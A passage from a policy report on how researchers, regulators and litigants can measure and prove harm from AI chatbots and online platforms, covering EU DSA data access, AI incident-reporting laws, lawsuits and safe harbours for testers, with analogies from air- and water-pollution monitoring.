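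Leaving the decision to the company has caused problems from the start. Jaursch, Ohme and Klinger (2024) found that application forms were often unclear and hard to find on the platforms' websites. Two years later, Weller wrote that procedures still differed widely between companies and that some companies were slow to answer. Companies and researchers also disagree about which data is public.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Act. One of the three breaches was X's failure to give researchers access to public data. X's terms of service prohibited eligible researchers from collecting this data with automated tools, and the Commission found that X's application process put unnecessary obstacles in their way. The other two breaches concerned X's paid blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The fine shows that the Commission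 will enforce Article 40(12), but it did not concern requests for internal data, which no company had yet received.

Access to public data would have helped in the Grok episode, because X could have supplied the exact number of images that outside estimates depended on. Article 40(12) is much less useful to researchers studying a chatbot like ChatGPT, because hardly any of its conversations are public.

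### The first year of requests for internal data

Article 40(4) was due to start working in February 2024, but the implementing rules took another 20 months, and the application portal opened at the end of October 2025. Demand had looked high. Of the 116 researchers who answered Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025), 103 planned to apply within a year, with an expected total of 602 applications.

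By 19 May 2026, coordinators across the EU had received only 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). If the 602 planned applications had been spread evenly over the year, more than 300 would have arrived by then. Researchers who answer a survey about data access are probably keener than most, and planning an application is much easier than writing one, especially because a study of several platforms needs a separate application for each.

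Weller told a conference in Hamburg on 16 September that coordinators had not approved any applications. By then, 80 working days had passed since the Commission's count in May, so all 49 applications should have had a decision if the time limit had run without interruption. Some had failed and others were still under review. Coordinators often go back to applicants several times. The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), the current text of the Irish statute, lets the regulator demand more information before it decides.

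In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe one refusal in unusual detail. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams affected Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably return, and for non-public data such as content users had reported and the company's internal moderation guidelines. They applied on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator found fault on five of the seven conditions and refused the application on 19 February 2026.

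Some faults were formal. The three researchers worked full time at universities but failed to prove that they belonged to a research organisation because their documents were not in English or Irish. The regulator also wanted more information on their independence from commercial interests, their security arrangements, why they had requested each kind of data over the chosen period, and how they would publish results without exposing personal data. Two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, and they had written the security plan to standards that research funders accept.

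Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They applied before the regulator had published its guidance, and they now advise universities to run each application as a legal procedure, involving their lawyers and security officers from the start. This is sensible advice for a large university, but it will favour institutions that can afford the staff. A small research group that notices a new harm can hardly assemble such a team and then wait 80 working days for an answer about a product that changes every few weeks.

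The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch made one of the first requests for data about a generative AI product, Google's AI Overviews. These machine-written summaries appear above the search results, and news publishers fear that people who read them no longer visit their sites. In *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, AlgorithmWatch says it asked how many people still click through to websites after a search and how many stay on Google's page. Only Google can count this for all its users. AlgorithmWatch filed the request with the German coordinator in the week the rules took effect. It had also tried in February 2024 to get data on chatbots before the European Parliament elections.

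AlgorithmWatch is probably not yet using vetted access for this study, although *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says it is. AlgorithmWatch describes a request and reports no outcome, and 12 days after that article appeared, Weller said that coordinators had approved nothing.

So far, the delays have come from writing the rules and vetting the researchers. Disputes with companies over trade secrets, security and the meaning of "data" can't begin until a coordinator sends the first reasoned request.

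### Does ChatGPT's designation cover the chats?

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service subject to the Act's strictest rules. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce systemic risks, pay for a yearly audit and give vetted researchers access to data. If a researcher applied at the beginning of January and the Irish regulator took the full 80 working days, the regulator would decide around the end of April, and OpenAI would receive a request only after that.

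The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine, a category written for services like Google and Bing. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format" (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can search the web. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* that OpenAI did not contest this.

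Most of the harm described in studies of chatbots occurs in conversation, and a person who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may never trigger a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision does not seem to separate the search function from the rest of ChatGPT. They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. If only ChatGPT's search function were covered, OpenAI could refuse a request for data about self-harm conversations by saying the Act does not apply to them.

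A good argument supports the wider reading. The Act requires a company to assess risks from its service and from "related systems", and the chat function could well be a related system, much as Vergnolle argued for Grok and X. Vetted researchers may request data on any risk covered by this duty. The two functions are also hard to separate, because ChatGPT can start a search without being asked, even halfway through a conversation. However, the user figures that triggered the designation count only people who used search, and a court might hesitate to extend a search engine's duties to private conversations that resemble messages.

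The narrow reading would also bias the sample. Conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web are probably more often about news, shopping and facts than about feelings. If researchers could examine only those, they could not use them to estimate what share of all conversations contain suicidal thoughts.

The question will probably take a long time to settle. The Commission could issue guidance, or OpenAI could challenge the first request it considers too broad. The online retailer Zalando challenged its designation in 2023, lost in September 2025 and has appealed. Amazon also lost and appealed. The courts have so far supported the Commission, but these cases concerned whether a service should be designated, not which of its functions the duties cover.

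Some of the new duties will make information public. OpenAI will have to publish reports on content moderation twice a year and a searchable archive of its advertisements. Advertisers can give ChatGPT "context hints" describing the conversations they want their ads to appear beside. Olaizola Rosenblat wants the archive to include these hints, because they would show whether a company can ask to appear next to someone describing symptoms of an illness. OpenAI may argue that it does not have to publish the hints because they describe topics rather than groups of people.

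The size threshold leaves out smaller services. A companion app with five million users in the EU might encourage far more dependence per user than ChatGPT does, but vetted researchers would have no right to its data.

### Reports that go to the authorities

Regulators can usually demand more data than researchers can. In October 2026, TikTok, X and Meta lost a High Court challenge in London and must give Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, "vast quantitative data" about how they moderate harmful content (Hudson, 2026, *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*). The case was the first legal test of Ofcom's power to demand such data under the Online Safety Act. The ruling does not give outside researchers a right to see the data.

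Several laws require AI companies to report harm without waiting for a demand.

| Law | What the company reports | To whom, and how fast | In effect from | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | National authorities, within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the widest harms | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | No right to the reports |
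| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and measures to correct them | The EU's AI Office, "without undue delay" | August 2025 | No right to the reports |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 | An anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
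| California SB 243 | How often a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services, and the operator's procedures for suicidal thoughts | The state's Office of Suicide Prevention, once a year | July 2027 for the reports | The office must publish data from the reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Serious safety incidents involving the most advanced models | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | January 2027 | A yearly report from the office |

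The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply first to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and later to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The duty to report incidents covers only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect until those rules apply.

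An ordinary chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If someone died after a long conversation with one, the duty to report would come from the separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which already apply. Those rules could cover ChatGPT and its main rivals. A small company that built a companion app on someone else's model might have no duty to report such a death, and the company that made the model might never hear about it.

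SB 53 covers a different sort of event, the "critical safety incident". This includes loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, that causes death or injury. It also includes harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. A hundred suicides, each involving a separate conversation, would not qualify. Members of the public can submit reports, but the law exempts the reports from California's public records law, so the public has no right to read what companies submitted. New York's law is similar in scope and, apart from its shorter deadline, adds little for someone who wants to measure harm to individual users.

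SB 243 comes closest to the Toxics Release Inventory, because it requires companies to report their number of crisis referrals every year and the state to publish it. But that number is a weak measure of harm. As with counts of incidents, a rise could mean more users in distress, more users altogether or a more sensitive detector. A chatbot that missed every sign of suicidal thoughts would report zero referrals and appear to be the safest. The reports would be much more useful if they also included the number of users and the share of a random sample of distressed conversations in which the chatbot failed to make a referral. It is also unclear whether a general assistant like ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot under the law, which excludes some customer service and productivity bots.

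### Disclosure through lawsuits

A party to a lawsuit can ask the court to order the other side to produce its records. This has exposed pollution that no public register listed. A West Virginia farmer whose cattle were dying sued the chemical company DuPont in 1999, and his lawyer, Rob Bilott, obtained more than 110,000 pages of its files. The files showed that DuPont had known for years about the dangers of PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. Bilott sent the evidence to the EPA, and in 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over its failure to report what it knew.

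The largest known order for chatbot records came from a copyright case. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their articles, and they wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced those articles. They asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

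Researchers on chatbot harm lack a random sample of that size. If a harm occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the sample would contain about 200 cases, enough to estimate its prevalence to within about 14%. But the publishers' lawyers may examine the logs only for the copyright case, under a court order that restricts who may see them. The sample also ends in late 2024, before the changes to GPT-4o and ChatGPT's memory that preceded many of the reported delusions.

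The disclosure affected the privacy of ChatGPT users who were not parties to the case, and OpenAI said that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with it. Some conversations may identify the person who wrote them even without names. An earlier order in the same case made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, from May to September 2025. The judges considered it sufficient protection to remove identifying details and limit who could see the logs. However, a vetted researcher who asked the EU for a much smaller set of conversations would first have to justify each kind of data and assess the risk to users.

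Lawsuits over deaths and injuries concern fewer people but reveal more about each one. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They had their son's conversations, and their complaint alleged that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If a court accepts that figure, it would show that the company had detected the danger, which a chat log alone could not establish. But this evidence would cover only one user, and many such cases settle before the public sees the internal records. A researcher with no claim against the company can't demand those records.

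### Access by agreement

Otherwise, outsiders need the developer's permission. Government institutes in the UK and the United States and private evaluators such as METR have tested leading models by agreement with developers, but mostly to find out what the models can do. They may receive an unreleased model, or a version without its usual refusals, but no records of how customers use the finished product.

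Developers have occasionally opened usage records as well. In a 2025 project on emotional reliance, OpenAI itself ran automatic classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions from ordinary users, while researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran a month-long experiment with almost 1,000 volunteers.

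## Can independent measurers be sued, and will their findings count as evidence?

People who measure harm without a company's agreement may end up in court, as defendants or as plaintiffs. The phrase "legal standing" covers three separate questions about them: whether they may measure and publish, whether a regulator or court may rely on their figures, and whether they may bring a case themselves. The answers can differ for the same person. For example, someone in Ohio can put a cheap air sensor on the porch and publish the readings, but state law stops the regulator from penalising a factory based on them.

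### Terms of service and anti-hacking law

To use a chatbot, a researcher has to accept the company's terms of service, which are a contract. These terms commonly forbid things that testers need to do, such as bypassing safety filters, collecting outputs automatically or registering with a false age. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and found that the terms of popular systems ruled out much of the published research on their flaws. A company that discovers a breach can close the researcher's account or sue.

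The United States also has an anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows both prosecutions and civil lawsuits against people who use a computer "without authorization" or go beyond the access they have. American courts have mostly rejected the view that breaking a website's terms counts as lack of authorisation, a reading that could make opening a test account a crime. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by inventing employers and job seekers, and a federal judge ruled that breaking the sites' terms would not in itself violate the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a number plate for money had not exceeded his access, because his job entitled him to use the database.

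Contract law is a more serious threat. The analytics firm hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and in 2022 a federal appeals court found that this probably did not violate the CFAA. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the firm accepted a $500,000 judgment. Researchers run a greater risk once a company has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the same appeals court found that a firm had violated the CFAA by continuing to access the site after Facebook sent it a warning letter and blocked its access. A tester who opens a new account after a suspension is therefore in a weaker position than one whose account is still active.

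Longpre and colleagues also worried about US copyright law, which forbids breaking digital locks on protected works. Supporters asked for an exemption for research on generative AI. Officials refused in October 2024, partly because they thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' terms rather than copyright law.

### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In February 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that later counted Grok's sexualised images, published *Toxic Twitter*. The report estimated that Twitter would earn up to $19 million a year in advertising from ten accounts reinstated after Elon Musk bought the network. The Center had collected 9,615 public tweets using a tool that runs Twitter's own search function. Twitter's terms prohibited automated collection, known as scraping, without its consent.

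The company, by then renamed X, sued in July 2023 and blamed the Center's publications for at least tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. One of its four claims was breach of contract, for the scraping. The other three concerned Brandwatch, an analytics firm that had licensed X's data. X alleged that the Center had logged in to Brandwatch with another charity's password, and that this violated the CFAA, interfered with X's contract with Brandwatch and induced Brandwatch to break it.

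In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer (2024) dismissed all four claims in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al*. "This case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech," he wrote. He dismissed the three state-law claims under California's statute against SLAPPs, or strategic lawsuits against public participation. The defendant first has to show that the claims arise from speech on a public issue, and Breyer held that gathering data for a report meets this test. The plaintiff then has to show that it will probably win. If it can't, the judge strikes out the claims before the expensive stages of a lawsuit begin.

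X failed at the second step because contract law compensates only for losses that the parties could have foreseen when they made the contract. The Center joined Twitter in 2019, when nobody could have foreseen that Musk would buy the company, restore banned accounts and lose advertisers over a report about them. The First Amendment was a further obstacle. Companies can't recover losses caused by other people's reactions to a publication unless they prove defamation, which for a public figure means showing that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. X had not claimed defamation, and it conceded that none of its alleged losses would have occurred if the Center had scraped the tweets without publishing anything.

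X then asked to add the cost of investigating the scraping and building defences against it. Breyer accepted that such costs raise no free-speech problem, but found it implausible that collecting 9,615 public tweets would require them. The CFAA claim failed because the law requires at least $5,000 of loss connected with technological harm, such as corrupted files. The servers belonged to Brandwatch, and X did not allege that anyone had damaged the data. On the remaining claims, Breyer found that X had not shown the Center caused Brandwatch to break its contract.

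The ruling does not establish that researchers may scrape, because Breyer did not decide whether the Center had broken X's terms or whether a ban on scraping is enforceable against research in the public interest. X has appealed, arguing that the judge converted its "vanilla" contract claims into a defamation claim it never made, according to MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024). X has a point that a contract ordinarily binds people whatever their motives for breaking it, but it chose to measure its losses by advertisers' reactions to the report.

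Civil-liberties groups want the appeals court to go well beyond the question of damages. In Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), they argue that California courts should refuse to enforce a scraping ban against journalists and researchers, because state law does not enforce contract terms that public policy clearly outweighs. Under that approach, courts would have to decide whose research serves the public. The appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026, and Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* lists it as awaiting a decision. The judges appeared sceptical of X's case, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One questioned its claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

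An AI company that sued over test accounts would have the same trouble proving a loss. The 1,200 API queries in the Center's *Fake Friend* study would have cost OpenAI very little to answer, and API users normally pay for their queries. But a researcher can win such a case and still end up much worse off. Breyer cited a survey of 167 researchers that found that more than 100 studies of X had been diverted, stalled or cancelled. Over half of those interviewed feared that X would sue them over their findings or data.

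The protection also depends on where the company sues. X has sued Media Matters in Texas and Ireland, after the group reported that advertisements appeared beside neo-Nazi posts. A California judge blocked the Irish case, but the appeals court lifted the block in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to seek it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). A monitor with readers in many countries may have to defend the same finding in several of them.

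### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise or rule that good-faith research will not lead to a lawsuit or the loss of an account. Longpre and colleagues ask AI companies to offer both a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow published rules, which would require them to report flaws promptly, respect users' privacy and avoid disrupting the service. Under the technical one, the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend these researchers' accounts and would offer an appeal if it did.

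Account suspension is the more common problem. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. The artist Reid Southen, a co-author, repeatedly lost access to Midjourney's image generator while showing that it reproduced copyrighted pictures. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney's terms at the time warned users that "we're going to come find You" if their copyright infringement cost the company money.

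By March 2024 several developers had safe harbours, but most covered only traditional security research, such as breaking into another user's account, so a researcher who got a chatbot to encourage self-harm would have had no protection. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so they could withdraw protection from research they disliked. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. In the 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and another group of colleagues still asked companies to adopt broad safe harbours and a shared reporting system similar to FLARE-AI, which came later.

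The main objection to such promises is that bad actors would exploit them. Someone trying to extract instructions for a weapon could claim to be testing the safeguards. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on conduct, judged afterwards. People who broke the law, misused what they found or ignored the disclosure rules would not qualify, so the company could still sue them. This is a good answer for lawsuits, which take place long after the event, but a weaker one for suspensions. The company has to decide on a suspension while the account is active, and a criminal may need only an afternoon to extract the instructions.

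The 2024 proposal offers two ways to deal with this. Universities or non-profit groups could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for their accounts, or an independent panel could review suspensions quickly. Advance approval keeps out more impostors, but it would probably favour established institutions, as the EU's vetting of researchers does. The independent panel would be better for a newspaper or parents' group.

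The disclosure rules need adapting too. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so the company can fix it before criminals learn of it. If a chatbot gives teenagers advice on hiding an eating disorder, secrecy does much less good, because teenagers can already get the advice and their parents would want a warning.

Companies cannot exempt testers from criminal law. Asking an image generator for sexual images of children can be a crime even if the purpose is to test it, so only governments can protect that research. In November 2025 the British government proposed a legal defence for testers it had authorised, including child-protection groups.

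### The credible-evidence rule of 1997

A safe harbour protects the tester but does not oblige anyone to act on the result. The same problem arose in American air-pollution law. Emission limits usually come with an official test method, and companies used to argue that only that method could prove a violation. A federal court in California accepted the argument in 1984, in a case about smoke from a steelworks. Under that ruling, a plant officially tested once a year could exceed its limit on the other 364 days with little risk of a penalty.

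In February 1997 the EPA changed its regulations to let regulators, citizens and the companies themselves use "any credible evidence" of a violation. The limit stays the same, and the evidence has to bear on whether the plant would have passed the official test. For example, records showing that a plant ran with its filter off would be good evidence, even if nobody measured the smoke that day. A bucket sample would prove little about a 30-day average, unless other records showed how long the release lasted. Industry groups challenged the rule, but in 1998 an appeals court dismissed their case as premature.

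The Clean Air Act lets the EPA bring a case on the basis of any information "available" to it, and pay a reward to people whose information leads to a penalty or conviction. Under these rules, a judge considers how good an outsider's measurement is and does not reject it merely because the instrument is missing from an official list, though the judge may still find it unpersuasive.

### State laws against community air data

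Since 2024, Louisiana, Ohio and Kentucky have passed laws that stop regulators from basing enforcement on air data that fall short of EPA-approved standards. Petrochemical trade associations backed Louisiana's law, according to Truthout's *Environmental Justice Groups Sue Over Louisiana Law Censoring Air Pollution Data*. Industry refused to back the version considered in West Virginia, so the details evidently matter even to the businesses such laws would protect.

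Louisiana's Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act also requires groups that do the measuring to use federally approved equipment if they want to allege a violation, and restricts how they analyse and share the data, as Michigan Public's *Community groups say Louisiana is trying to stop them from monitoring* (2025) explains. The state can seek penalties of up to $32,500 a day, plus $1 million for an intentional breach, but is not known to have done so.

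An approved monitoring site costs $791,000, plus $150,000 to $200,000 a year to run, according to a state report cited in Public Citizen's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The purchase price would buy more than 3,000 PurpleAir sensors. Requiring residents' groups to use approved equipment therefore comes close to banning them from alleging violations.

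David Cresson of the Louisiana Chemical Association defended the law, saying that it aims to base regulatory action on "high-quality, validated science" and leaves residents free to raise concerns and publish findings (AM 920 The Answer's *Louisiana stifles community air monitoring with threat of million-dollar fines*). The concern about reliability is reasonable, since cheap sensors can read too high in humid weather and a factory should not be fined for that. But under the credible-evidence rule, a judge can already give a poor reading little weight. A regulator could also respond to a cheap sensor's alarm by sending an inspector with an approved instrument, which would protect the factory from a false reading while still making use of the warning.

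Critics say the law's real purpose is to silence residents. *La. law stifles community groups' air monitoring*, by Brook, reports their objection that the law applies to community groups but exempts industry. The exemption undermines the reliability argument, since a badly placed sensor gives the same wrong reading whoever owns it. The law's requirements also depend on what a group says. A group can use any instrument if it publishes a benzene reading without comment, but it needs an approved one to allege a violation based on that reading.

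Six community groups challenged the law in May 2025, in Environmental Integrity Project's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025). They argue that it violates their rights to free speech and to petition the government and conflicts with the Clean Air Act. The American Thoracic Society, which represents lung specialists, asked to file a brief supporting them in Association for Advancing Participatory Sciences' *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The state replied that the law is only a rule of evidence and doesn't restrict what the groups do. By September 2025 the state had asked the judge to dismiss the case, and the groups had asked for a ruling in their favour without a trial.

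The state's defence mixes the right to publish readings with their weight as evidence. If the judge accepted it, residents would be free to publish their readings, but Louisiana's regulator still could not act on them. Residents would have to take their evidence to the EPA or a federal court, because a state's power to tell its own officials which data to ignore doesn't extend to what those bodies consider under federal law.

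### Citizen suits and the pellets in Texas

Private citizens can enforce several American environmental laws. Under the Clean Air Act, "any person" may sue over a breach of an emission limit after giving the EPA and the state 60 days' notice. The Clean Water Act has a similar provision. A citizen suit generally can't proceed if the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court, and any penalties go to the US Treasury.

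The plaintiff also needs standing. In federal court, this means that the plaintiff has suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a court can remedy it. The injury can be modest. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court held that it was enough that people had stopped using a river because they reasonably feared the mercury in it, even though the trial judge had found no proven harm to the river.

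Formosa Plastics makes plastic pellets at a plant in Point Comfort, on the Texas coast. Its permit banned it from discharging more than trace amounts of floating solids. Starting in 2016, Diane Wilson, a retired shrimper, and other volunteers waded along the shores and creeks, collecting pellets and powder and recording where and when they found them. Wilson and a local group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, sued the company in 2017. They brought 2,428 samples to the trial, along with photographs and videos.

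In June 2019 Judge Kenneth Hoyt found that Formosa had broken its permit, and called the violations "enormous" and the company a "serial offender". Formosa then agreed to pay $50 million towards environmental projects and to stop discharging plastic. The state regulator had fined it about $122,000 earlier that year.

Few other monitors have all the advantages these volunteers had. The permit set a limit that a person could check by eye, so nobody had to calibrate an instrument. Pellets stay where they wash up, so the volunteers could collect them and show them to a judge, whereas a gas disperses within hours. The plant was also the obvious source. Still, the case shows that a court will accept volunteers' evidence when the legal limit is clear and the records are careful.

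European law also lets residents challenge where official air pollution monitors are placed. Lies Craeynest and other residents of Brussels complained that the region was not measuring nitrogen dioxide on its most polluted streets. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice ruled that people directly affected by pollution above the limits can ask a national court to check whether the authorities have followed EU rules on placing monitors, which require some to be where people face the highest concentrations. If the authorities haven't, the court must be able to order them to comply. The Court also ruled that a yearly average above the limit at a single monitor is enough for a breach, so a city can't avoid one by averaging readings across the whole zone. A 2024 directive puts the right to challenge monitor locations into legislation, and member states have to adopt it into national law by 11 December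 2026.

No AI law gives affected people a similar right, which would let them challenge how an official sample was drawn. For example, if a regulator accepted an audit of ChatGPT's search function that left out ordinary conversations, users could ask a court whether the audit had covered the uses where harm was likely.

### Who can sue over AI, and with what evidence?

AI law offers outsiders several ways to complain and a few ways to sue, but it has no general equivalent of the citizen suit.

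| Law | Who can use it? | What can they do? | What must they show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach | Complain to a national authority | Grounds for the suspicion, with no set standard of evidence |
| EU Representative Actions Directive | Approved consumer organisations | Ask a court to stop a breach of the AI Act, or to compensate consumers | A breach that harms, or may harm, consumers as a group |
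| EU Product Liability Directive, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | People whom a defective product has harmed | Claim compensation, including for medically recognised psychological harm | A defect, damage and a causal link |
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | People injured by a breach of the law | Claim damages of at least $1,000 per breach, and ask for a court order | An injury that results from the breach |
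| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | Seek penalties from the largest developers | A breach of the law |

Consumer organisations in the EU are closest to the position of the Texas volunteers, because they don't need to find a particular victim. But the AI Act has few requirements for ordinary chatbots, so these organisations might win a case over a missing label saying that the user is talking to a machine and still have no case over harmful advice.

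People who were harmed themselves have a stronger position. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide, pursue a claim that the companion chatbot Character.AI was a defective product. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claim. Users who saw a harmful answer but were not harmed would find it hard to sue in federal court. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists, but the Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses claim damages for it.

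A researcher who tests an AI by posing as a depressed 13-year-old has not suffered the injury that SB 243 requires for a lawsuit. The Supreme Court did let a housing tester sue in *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982). She was a Black woman who had posed as a flat-hunter and been falsely told that nothing was available, and the Court allowed her claim because the statute gave everyone a right to truthful information about housing. AI laws rarely give the public such a right. An organisation also can't sue just because it spent money on tests, since the Court ruled in 2024 that groups cannot "spend" their way into standing.

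The District of Columbia's consumer-protection law expressly lets a non-profit group sue over a product it bought to test. A group that found a chatbot didn't meet its maker's safety promises could try to sue in the District's own courts, which don't have to apply the federal limits on standing in the same way.

None of the laws in the table specifies what an outside measurement of AI harm must contain. In an American federal court, the general rule on expert evidence would apply. The judge asks whether the expert used a reliable method and applied it properly, and may consider the method's known error rate, whether other experts have reviewed it, and whether standards exist for carrying it out. A monitor whose AI classifier has no published false positive rate would be open to challenge on its error rate. In August 2025 a federal judicial committee proposed applying the same test to machine-generated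 evidence that a party offers without an expert, which could include a classifier's labels.

The evidence a case needs also depends on the claim. To win compensation for one death, a family has to show what the chatbot told that person and what difference it made. Prevalence in the whole population doesn't prove either, but a test published six months before the death could help to show that the company knew about the fault and that a safer design was possible.

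Under the new EU product liability rules, claimants who present enough evidence to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A careful outside study using test accounts might be enough to get such an order, and the company's own logs could then settle the claim.

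Regulators could also copy the credible-evidence rule, but it allows outside evidence only on whether a plant would have passed an official test, and no law sets a limit on how often a chatbot may mishandle a suicidal user. If legislators adopt an official test without a credible-evidence clause, companies could argue, as polluters once did, that only that test can prove a breach. Until such a test exists, companies' specific promises, such as OpenAI's parental alerts, are the easiest standard to enforce, because American consumer law already prohibits deceptive claims.

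## What happens when independent and official figures disagree?

A judge or regulator who accepts outside evidence may still face two conflicting figures. One side may have falsified its numbers, but figures produced honestly can also differ because the two sides defined the harm differently, covered different places or dates, or sampled differently, or because an instrument was inaccurate.

| Cause | Typical sign | Check |
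|---|---|---|
| Definition | The figures use different units, thresholds or averaging periods | Recalculate both from the same cases under one definition |
| Coverage | One figure leaves out places, products or dates | Compare only what both figures cover |
| Selection of samples | The cases one side chose are unusually good or bad | Ask for every case, including the discarded ones and the reasons, or draw a new random sample |
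| Instrument error | The gap remains when both sides measure the same thing in the same place | Run the instruments side by side, or test both on known samples |
| Falsification | Readings bunch just under a limit, contradict one another, or diverge mainly when someone has a reason to hide them | Compare with original records, or with a source the suspect can't alter |

Checking definitions and coverage often takes only the documentation behind each figure, so it makes sense to do this before accusing anyone of fraud. Finding one cause doesn't rule out the others. In Beijing, the two sides measured different things, and some of the official readings were probably also false.

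### Coarse and fine particles in Beijing

The US embassy in Beijing installed an air monitor in 2008 to advise its staff, and began posting hourly readings on Twitter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Embassy air quality data undercut China’s own assessments*, the reading on 9 October 2011 exceeded the top of the American scale, while the city rated that day's air "slightly polluted".

Much of the gap arose because the embassy and the city measured different pollutants. The embassy measured PM2.5, particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres, which come largely from burning fuel and can penetrate deep into the lungs. The city's index used PM10, which includes coarser dust, along with sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide. Beijing had moved steelworks out of the city and cut coal heating, and tree planting had reduced the dust storms, but the number of cars had risen from 3.5 million to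 5 million in three years. Coarse dust could therefore fall without a fall in fine particles.

The averaging periods differed too. Time magazine compared the two sources on 18 June 2009, when the embassy's reading stayed at 500 for several hours and the official website gave a single figure for the 24 hours up to noon. If the reading was 500 for six hours and 100 for the other 18, the daily average would be 200. Someone who compared the embassy's worst hour with the city's daily figure would see a contradiction even if both were right.

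In July 2009 a Chinese Foreign Ministry official complained that the embassy's readings conflicted with China's and were causing "confusion" and undesirable "social consequences". China asked the embassy to stop publishing them. A better objection was that one monitor can't represent a whole city, which an embassy spokesperson had already conceded to Time. Comparing the embassy's monitor with the nearest official station would have tested that objection, but the city did not publish PM2.5 readings.

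The official figures also showed signs of falsification. The government judged local officials partly by the number of "blue sky days", when pollution stayed under a set level, and Beijing reported 286 in 2010. Steven Andrews, an American consultant, accused the city of moving its monitoring to cleaner areas and of reporting suspiciously many days just under the cutoff. The deputy head of the city's environment bureau denied it. Later analysis of the readings for 2008 to 2013 found the same excess just under the cutoff, but not in the embassy's data.

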